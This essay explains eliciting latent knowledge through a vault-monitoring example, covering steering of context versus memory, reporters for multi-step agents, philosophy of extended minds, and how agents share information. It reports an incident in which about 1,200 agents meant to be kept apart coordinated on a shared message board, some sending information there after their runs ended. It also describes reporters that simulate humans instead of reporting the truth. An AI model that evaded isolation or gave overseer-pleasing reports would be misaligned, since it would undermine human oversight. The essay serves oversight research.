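0.49 ln(0.49/0.001) + 0.51 ln(0.51/0.999) ≈ 2.7 nats.

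If one training question in 10,000 concerns X, losing the warning raises the average loss by only about 0.0003 nats. Training could easily lose the warning in exchange for a slight improvement on routine maintenance. Because the owners have the manual, they can guard against this by writing several differently worded questions about each of its warnings. They can't do this for whatever else the predictor learned in training.

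### When the context contradicts the weights

The manual may also disagree with what the predictor already learned. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) studied such conflicts using questions with misleading passages. In one dataset, NQSwap, a false answer replaces the original in each passage. A linear probe on the activations could detect whether a passage contradicted the model's memory, and it worked best at the middle layers.

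Their method, SpARE, changes whether the model follows the passage or its memory. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list z, with most entries at zero. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable feature. The researchers collected cases where the model had followed the passage and cases where it had followed its memory. They then selected the entries that were most informative about which source the model would use, and sorted them into "context" features and "memory" features according to which kind of case they were more active in.

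To steer the model towards its memory, SpARE subtracts min(zᵢ, cᵢ) from each context feature, where cᵢ is that feature's average when the model follows the passage. It raises each memory feature to its own average, mᵢ, by adding max(mᵢ − zᵢ, 0). For example, it subtracts 2 from a context feature with zᵢ = 2 and cᵢ = 3, and adds 3 to a memory feature with zᵢ = 1 and mᵢ = 4. It then converts these changes into a change to h at the last token of the prompt.

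Without steering, Llama 3 8B gave the remembered answer to 26.6% of the NQSwap questions and the passage's answer to 42.7%. Steering towards memory raised the first figure to 47.5%, and steering towards the passage raised the second to 77.7%. For Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the share of remembered answers from 26.3% to 44.1% and the share of passage answers from 46.0% to 73.8%. The remembered answer is evidently still available in many cases where the model gives the passage's answer, although even with steering the models gave the remembered answer less than half the time.

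Steering towards memory also made the conflict harder for the probe to detect, so an overseer who wants a warning that the sources disagree should run the probe before steering the model.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that many of the features SpARE changes have little effect, and that some single features work better than the whole set. Their method selects features that many other features activate, and needs only eight in Gemma 2 9B. They tested it on questions where the model had ignored the passage. Averaged over three models and two datasets, it made the model follow the passage 66.8% of the time, versus 56.7% for SpARE. More than half of that difference comes from one combination of model and dataset, where SpARE used poorly chosen layers. Without that combination, the averages are 65.0%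 and 59.4%.

When there is no conflict, the newer method lowers accuracy much less than SpARE does. On NQSwap questions of that kind, Gemma's accuracy was 100% without steering, 99.2% with the newer method and 76.8% with SpARE. The features work largely by directing more attention to the answer in the passage, which raises aᵢ for those tokens in the attention formula. Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the model should follow the passage.

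### Which source is right

That assumption would be dangerous in the vault, because a thief who can edit the manual could make any plan look safe. Always trusting the weights is no better. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a passage mentions that Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the question asks for a notable award he is known for. Steered towards its memory, Llama 2 7B answers "Turing Award", which is true but misses the more recent prize. In another example, a passage claims that Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off", and the same steering gives the right answer, Taylor Swift. The features determine which source the model uses, but they don't indicate which source is correct.

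The answers don't show what the model believes either. When someone supplies a passage and then asks who wrote a song, it isn't clear whether they want the truth or the passage's answer. A model that replies "Geoffrey Hinton" might represent the passage as false and still treat the question as a reading test. Its activations could contain both "according to this passage, Hinton wrote it" and "Taylor Swift wrote it", which are consistent. A probe that detected only the link between Hinton and the song couldn't distinguish what the model has read from what it believes.

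If knowledge has to be true, the model can know at most one of two contradictory claims. For a decision about one plan, what matters is the estimate that the predictor reaches from both. Suppose that its weights hold the 49% risk of tampering with X, and that a new edition of the manual puts the risk at 0.1%, because engineers have repaired the camera. If the predictor gives the new edition a 90% chance of being right, the risk of tampering is

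0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 5.0%,

and the chance of losing the diamond is about 6.4%. The owners' limit is 4.8%, so they should reject the plan. They should approve it only if the new edition has at least a 94% chance of being right.

A direct translator would report 6.4%. A human simulator that models owners who trust their own manual would report 2.1%, and the owners would approve the plan. The owners should also ask how far the estimate depends on the manual, since they may have better information than the predictor about whether the repair took place. A good answer would give the chance of loss as 2.1% if the new edition is right and 45.1% if it is wrong. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide the disagreement between the predictor's sources, even though each number accurately reflects one of them.

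The owners can check such an answer by taking the manual away and running the forecast again. How easily they can do this depends on the form they chose:

| Form of the manual | What the owners would have to do |
|---|---|
| Text in the context | Delete it |
| Trained cache | Unload it |
| Separate adapter | Detach it |
| Ordinary training of all the weights | Go back to a copy of the model from before the training |

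If the forecast rises to 45.1% without the manual, the owners know that their approval would depend on the repair, and they can send someone to inspect the camera. If they trained the manual into all the weights and kept no earlier copy, they can still ask the predictor what it would have expected before the repair, but they have no original forecast to compare with its answer.

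## An agent with notes, retrieval and tools: who knows?

Knowledge is harder to locate in an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps. An agent searches files, writes notes for its own later use and runs other programs. The information it needs in one situation may be partly in its weights, partly in text and partly inside a program that it can run but not inspect.

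Suppose that an agent watches the SmartVault overnight and has to decide whether to call a guard. Three pieces of information bear on the decision:

- A line in a log file records that panel 7, a type K panel, opened at 02:14.
- The model's weights hold the fact that type K panels feed the camera, so anyone who opens one could replace the live picture with a recording.
- An external program computes which of the building's video feeds is live. Tonight it finds that the feed on the owners' screen is not.

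Some invented numbers show how much depends on combining them. Someone tampers with the camera on one night in 1,000. Panel 7 opens on 1% of ordinary nights and on 90% of nights with tampering. The program reports that the screen's feed isn't live on 2% of ordinary nights, because of network delays, and on 95% of nights with tampering. If the two signs are otherwise independent, the odds of tampering are

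(0.001 / 0.999) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.95 / 0.02) ≈ 4.28,

which is a probability of 81%. Someone who doesn't know what type K panels do has no reason to connect the open panel with the camera, so the log line doesn't change their estimate.

| Information combined | Chance of tampering |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The program's result, with or without the log line | 4.5% |
| The log line and the fact about panels | 8.3% |
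| All three | 81% |

If calling the guard is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%, the agent should call only when it has combined all three. Where it combines them determines where a reporter has to look.

### One forward pass

In the simplest arrangement, the log line and the program's result are both in the model's context. Just before the model answers, a single forward pass combines them with what it has learned about type K panels.

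A reporter should then read the activations at the end of the prompt, in layers late enough for the model to have combined the evidence. At the log line, it would find 8.3% at most, because the model reads left to right and the program's result comes later. If the model doesn't recall what type K panels do, an honest reporter will give 4.5%.

Even a reporter that reads 81% doesn't show where that figure came from. A forged log line would produce the same activations as a true one. To trace the figure, the owners can delete the log line, which should lower the estimate to 4.5%, or the program's result, which should lower it to 8.3%. They can't delete the fact about panels as easily, but they can tell the model that type K panels carry only lighting cables and see whether the estimate falls.

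### Several steps with notes

The agent could also work in stages, clearing its context after each one and keeping only its notes. It reads the log and writes "One panel opened overnight." Then it runs the program and writes "Screen feed not live." In the last stage it reads both notes and decides.

The first note omits the panel's number and type, so nothing in the last step prompts the model to recall what type K panels do. The model arrives at 4.5% and doesn't call the guard. A reporter on the first step would find 8.3% at most, and one on the last step would find 4.5%. Both reports would be honest. The agent had all the information it needed to reach 81%, but none of its forward passes contained that figure.

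Notes can also omit the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives only a 10% chance that type K panels feed the camera. The open panel should then multiply the odds of tampering by 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.9 instead of 90, and the final estimate should be 32%. If the note is simply "Panel 7 feeds the camera", the last step produces an estimate of 81%, and its activations contain no trace of the earlier uncertainty.

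The owners therefore need a reporter on every step that writes or reads a note, and they should compare each step's activations with the note's text. That would expose the lost doubt, but it would not produce the missing 81%, because the reporter has no activations to read it from until a single step has both the full log line and the program's result.

### The program decides

Now suppose the model sends the program the log line and the fact about type K panels. The program checks the feeds, does the calculation and returns only "Call the guard." The 81% is a variable in the program, so a reporter on the model may find only that the program recommended a guard.

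The owners would have to attach something to the program too. If it is ordinary code, they can log its variables and don't need a reporter. If it is another neural network, they need a second reporter for that network. Either way, they wouldn't learn whether the program's inputs were right, because the program can't check the information it got from the model about type K panels.

Sometimes the model could work out the missing figure. Once panel 7 has opened, the program recommends a guard only if the screen's feed isn't live, because with a live feed the chance of tampering is about 0.5%. If the model knows this rule, it can infer the 81% from the recommendation. Otherwise it can only follow the advice, and the most a reporter could find in its activations is "the program is usually right".

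### A predictor with a scratchspace

Christiano and colleagues discussed a similar case in a 2021 appendix on predictors that do their own optimisation. The predictor has a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be pen and paper or an external calculating device. It uses an inner model of the world to choose the actions in the scratchspace that will lead to the best prediction of the footage. In the vault, the inner model might imply that comparing the video feeds would be informative, and the predictor would then write a program to compare them.

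"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) does not treat reasoning in steps as a special difficulty. It suggests that a chain of logical deductions would behave much like inference in a Bayes net, and that a direct translator might learn what the intermediate statements mean. A difficulty arises when part of the predictor does its own learning. For example, a predictor might work out what kinds of objects are in a scene and then train a small model of them, while processing that input, to simulate them faster. The small model may have latent knowledge in its own format, so the reporter has to solve a small ELK problem for each input. The reporter could score equally well in training by building an inner human simulator instead.

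With a scratchspace, latent knowledge can arise in at least two places. One is the inner model, which predicted that a certain algorithm would help. The other is the algorithm, once it is running. Christiano and colleagues think the same ideas could apply to both, so the large ELK problem becomes two smaller ones. They describe three tentative approaches:

- Imitative generalization would search for the inner model in a form that people can use, and ELK would then apply to that model. In the vault, people would learn what type K panels do and could write the comparison program themselves.
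- The owners could ask for a certificate along with each answer, meaning evidence that the answer is good. An example is evidence that it comes from the fastest function that gives good judgments in the training cases. To produce such evidence, the predictor might have to solve ELK for its own inner model.
- The owners could change nothing, and hope that a predictor trained on the usual ELK objective will use its inner model honestly to answer questions.

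They are sceptical of changing nothing. A sufficiently powerful model probably "knows" whether an input could have appeared in training. If it reasons only about how to get a low training loss, it may behave very badly on inputs that could not have appeared there.

They also had very little idea how hard ELK would be for such predictors, and thought it might be straightforward or might contain most of the difficulty. They expected a realistic system to have many inner models that are hard to tell apart, and thought the algorithm in the scratchspace might even be a new AI system of a completely different design. They would leave that problem to future people and AI systems, as long as the predictor had an adequate motive to solve it. They believed imitative generalization would provide the motive, but were unsure about the other two approaches.

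Today's agents store their notes and programs outside the network, which makes that half of their knowledge easier to examine. Engineers can keep copies, and a short program with named variables has little latent knowledge to elicit. This advantage disappears when the tool is itself a trained network.

### Otto's notebook

If the diamond disappears, the owners will want to know whether the agent knew about the panel. The agent could open the file containing the log line at any time, but it might seem odd to count a file's contents as part of what anyone knows.

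Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's dispositional beliefs can sometimes include information stored outside the body. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

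Not everything a person could look up counts as something they believe. Clark and Chalmers list several features of Otto's case that support counting the information in his notebook as his beliefs. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can get the information easily and accepts it automatically. He also consciously endorsed it in the past, and wrote it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last feature is necessary.

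The agent's notes fit this description quite well, since the agent wrote them, reads them at every step and acts on them. The log fits less well if the agent opens it only now and then. The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, points out that one part of it concerns processing, as when someone always carries and uses a calculator, and the other concerns beliefs like Otto's. The program resembles the calculator, so it could be part of how the agent thinks even if none of its variables are among the agent's beliefs.

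A thief could exploit an agent that automatically accepts every log entry, so the owners would prefer one that checks entries against other evidence. But Clark and Chalmers's test requires automatic acceptance, so the more an agent doubts the log, the weaker the case for counting the log as part of what it believes.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that defenders of the extended mind confuse being causally connected to a mental process with being part of one. Otto's brain interacts closely with his notebook, but that doesn't make the notebook part of his thinking. They also argue that the marks in it have meaning only because people have agreed on a language, whereas the content of mental states doesn't depend on such agreement. Human memory also follows patterns that notebooks don't, such as better recall for the first and last items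 in a list. Clark answered that defenders claim only that the notebook is part of a larger system that thinks, not that it thinks by itself.

The point about agreed meanings is useful for ELK even if it doesn't settle where minds end. Anyone who knows English can read "Panel 7 feeds the camera" in a note, but no convention assigns a meaning to the activations that represent the same fact, so researchers need a reporter to find out what they mean. Adams and Aizawa's boundary therefore nearly matches the one between material that needs a reporter and material that doesn't. The exception is a neural network that the agent uses as a tool, which is outside the model but has activations that are just as hard to read.

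### The man who memorised the rule book

John Searle argued that a system can produce the right answers without understanding them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes back symbols that make excellent answers. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running such a program.

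The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. This is much like the suggestion that the model, its notes and its tools know something together.

Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, including the rules, and do all the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room. The system now contains nothing that isn't in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that there are now two systems in one head, and that the English-speaking one's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other fails too. Searle thinks this assumes what they need to prove.

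Both arguments rely on moving information into or out of the head. Clark and Chalmers move an address from memory into a notebook and say that the person still has the belief. Searle moves a rule book into memory and says that this produces no understanding. They disagree about minds, but on either view it doesn't matter much whether the information is inside or outside the head.

Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the man passes back the symbols for "yes". If they ask him in English, he will sincerely say that he has no idea. Memorising the rules doesn't help, because he still can't connect the symbols with cameras. A reporter that relied on his English answers would miss the tampering, even though everything needed for the answer is in his head. Elhelo and colleagues found a milder form of this in language models, which can retrieve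 a fact for one task but not for another.

Searle's argument is about whether the room understands its symbols, so it doesn't rule out a reporter finding a state that reliably tracks tampering. Even if Searle is right, the owners could use that state to protect the diamond. But they would need a further argument to call the result the system's beliefs.

### Model, instance, thread and character

So far "the agent" has stood for several things. In an abstract for a talk on *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers, the same philosopher who wrote about Otto, describes our conversation partners as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He argues that they are virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, and identifies them neither with abstract models nor with hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his candidates and those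 of other philosophers. Each would know something different in the vault:

| Candidate | What it is | What it would have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function defined by an architecture and its weights | The fact about type K panels, but never tonight's log line |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | The steps that happen to reach that hardware |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The fact about panels and whatever is in the context |
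| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | The conversation, plus whatever the current model knows about panels |
| Character | The persona whose words the model produces | Whatever suits the role |

Chalmers rejects the model as the interlocutor because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the physical instance because a server in New York may process one question and a server in Texas the next, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online post about his argument, compares the virtual entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which customers can rely on to keep their purchases even though machines around the world implement it.

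The choice between a virtual instance and a thread matters when a service passes a conversation from one model to another. Suppose a large model reads the log and a smaller one, which never learned about type K panels, makes the decision. On the thread view, which Chalmers favours, the same individual lasts through the night but loses a belief. On the virtual instance view, a second individual, which never had the belief, replaces the first. Either way, the owners will find the fact about the panels only in the large model, unless that model wrote it down.

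Another difficulty arises when the model plays a character. If a user asks it to play a night watchman who knows nothing about electronics, it may say in character that the picture looks fine while its activations contain the 81%. A good reporter would give the model's estimate, not the watchman's. Chalmers considers identifying the individual with a persona but doesn't favour it. Beckmann and Butlin think he dismisses personas too quickly, because researchers have found directions in activations that organise a model's dispositions into recognisable characters. They propose two views that tie the individual to a persona as well as to an instance or a model.

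Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch rejects all the candidates that are supposed to last through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that this is too little for a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows token 101, it draws on the 100 earlier positions through 8 heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 separate links, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers.

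These vectors connect the steps a lot, but like other activations, they save the model work and add no facts beyond those in the transcript and the weights. In the vault, the reply holds only while the context lasts. When the agent clears its context and keeps its notes, those links disappear, and only text and weights connect the steps, as Birch describes.

Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer, and cite others who think that the right way to count language models depends on the purpose. Prediction is one such purpose. They also describe an interpretationist view, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires let us predict its behaviour well enough. When the program returns only "Call the guard", we can predict the call equally well by saying that the whole system believes someone has tampered with the camera or that the model believes the program is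 reliable. But the owners can learn what is wrong in the vault only from the first description.

### Information spread among agents

Several agents may each have part of the information. If they run on the same weights, they start with the same general knowledge, though they may not all recall it, and differ mainly in what they have read. One might have read the log line and another the program's result.

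Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from the members' information taken together. Let R_i be the set of situations that agent i can't rule out. Agent i knows a fact if it holds in every situation in R_i. The group has distributed knowledge of the fact if it holds in every situation in

R_1 ∩ R_2 ∩ … ∩ R_n,

the situations that nobody can rule out. For example, one agent knows that either feed 1 or feed 2 is live, and another knows that feed 1 isn't. Together they have distributed knowledge that feed 2 is live, though neither knows it. The definition says nothing about whether they ever exchange messages, or whether anyone does the reasoning.

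An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how information can spread when agents exchange messages. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied it on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. The agents often asked for help on the first evening, and later most messages shared information and ideas.

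About ten hours after one agent started the board, a newer agent with the same task found it. The older agent gave the newer one a dossier of the work so far. The newer agent became a coordinator and assigned work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the board automatically after they had stopped running.

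Mistakes also spread through the board. The older agent wrongly told the newer one that the scoring system would check how an agent had obtained its answer. Someone reading the newer agent's activations might have found this belief but no sign that it came from another agent.

Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together reached some results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That is evidence that the agents shared useful information, but it doesn't require a group mind that knew everything on the board. Clark and Chalmers would at least consider that one agent's beliefs might be partly in another. They see no reason in principle why one partner in an unusually interdependent couple couldn't do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. But they would expect a high degree of trust, reliance and access, and an agent that read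 a few messages before its run ended would hardly qualify.

### Tracing a decision without naming an owner

The owners might decide that they don't need to know who knew. They could ask instead which information led to each decision, where it came from and which step or program used it. This is in the spirit of Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, who warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. On this view, "the agent knew" is at best shorthand for a record like this one:

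| Information | Source | Chance of tampering without it | Would the agent still call the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 7 opened at 02:14 | Log file | 4.5% | No |
| Type K panels feed the camera | Model's weights | 4.5% | No |
| The screen's feed isn't live | External program | 8.3% | No |

The owners can see from the record what to check before they act, whatever anyone thinks about Otto or the Chinese room. Because the call needed all three items, arguing over which component really knew would achieve little.

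Real records are harder to make. A fact in the weights has no name like a file's or output like a program's, so the owners would have to infer its role by changing the input or the activations. Removing one item at a time also fails when two items supply the same information. If a second log records the opening of panel 7, deleting either one alone leaves the estimate at 81%, so neither appears to matter. To be sure, the owners would have to try combinations, and 20 items have more than a million. Even the history of who sent what to whom can be hard to recover. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the messages and their times, and they warn that both may contain errors.

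The view also leaves out some questions that depend on who holds the information. Beckmann and Butlin want to identify individuals partly because some of these systems might deserve moral protection, and a record of information doesn't show who, if anyone, could be harmed. ELK also requires choosing a holder, because a direct translator has to translate a particular estimate. When different steps contain estimates of 8.3%, 4.5% and 81%, "What does the system think?" has no answer until the system's owners specify a step.

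A record of one decision can also miss information that the agent had but didn't use. In the case of the careless notes, the record for the decision not to call the guard would list two true entries, "One panel opened overnight" and "Screen feed not live", but would not mention type K panels.
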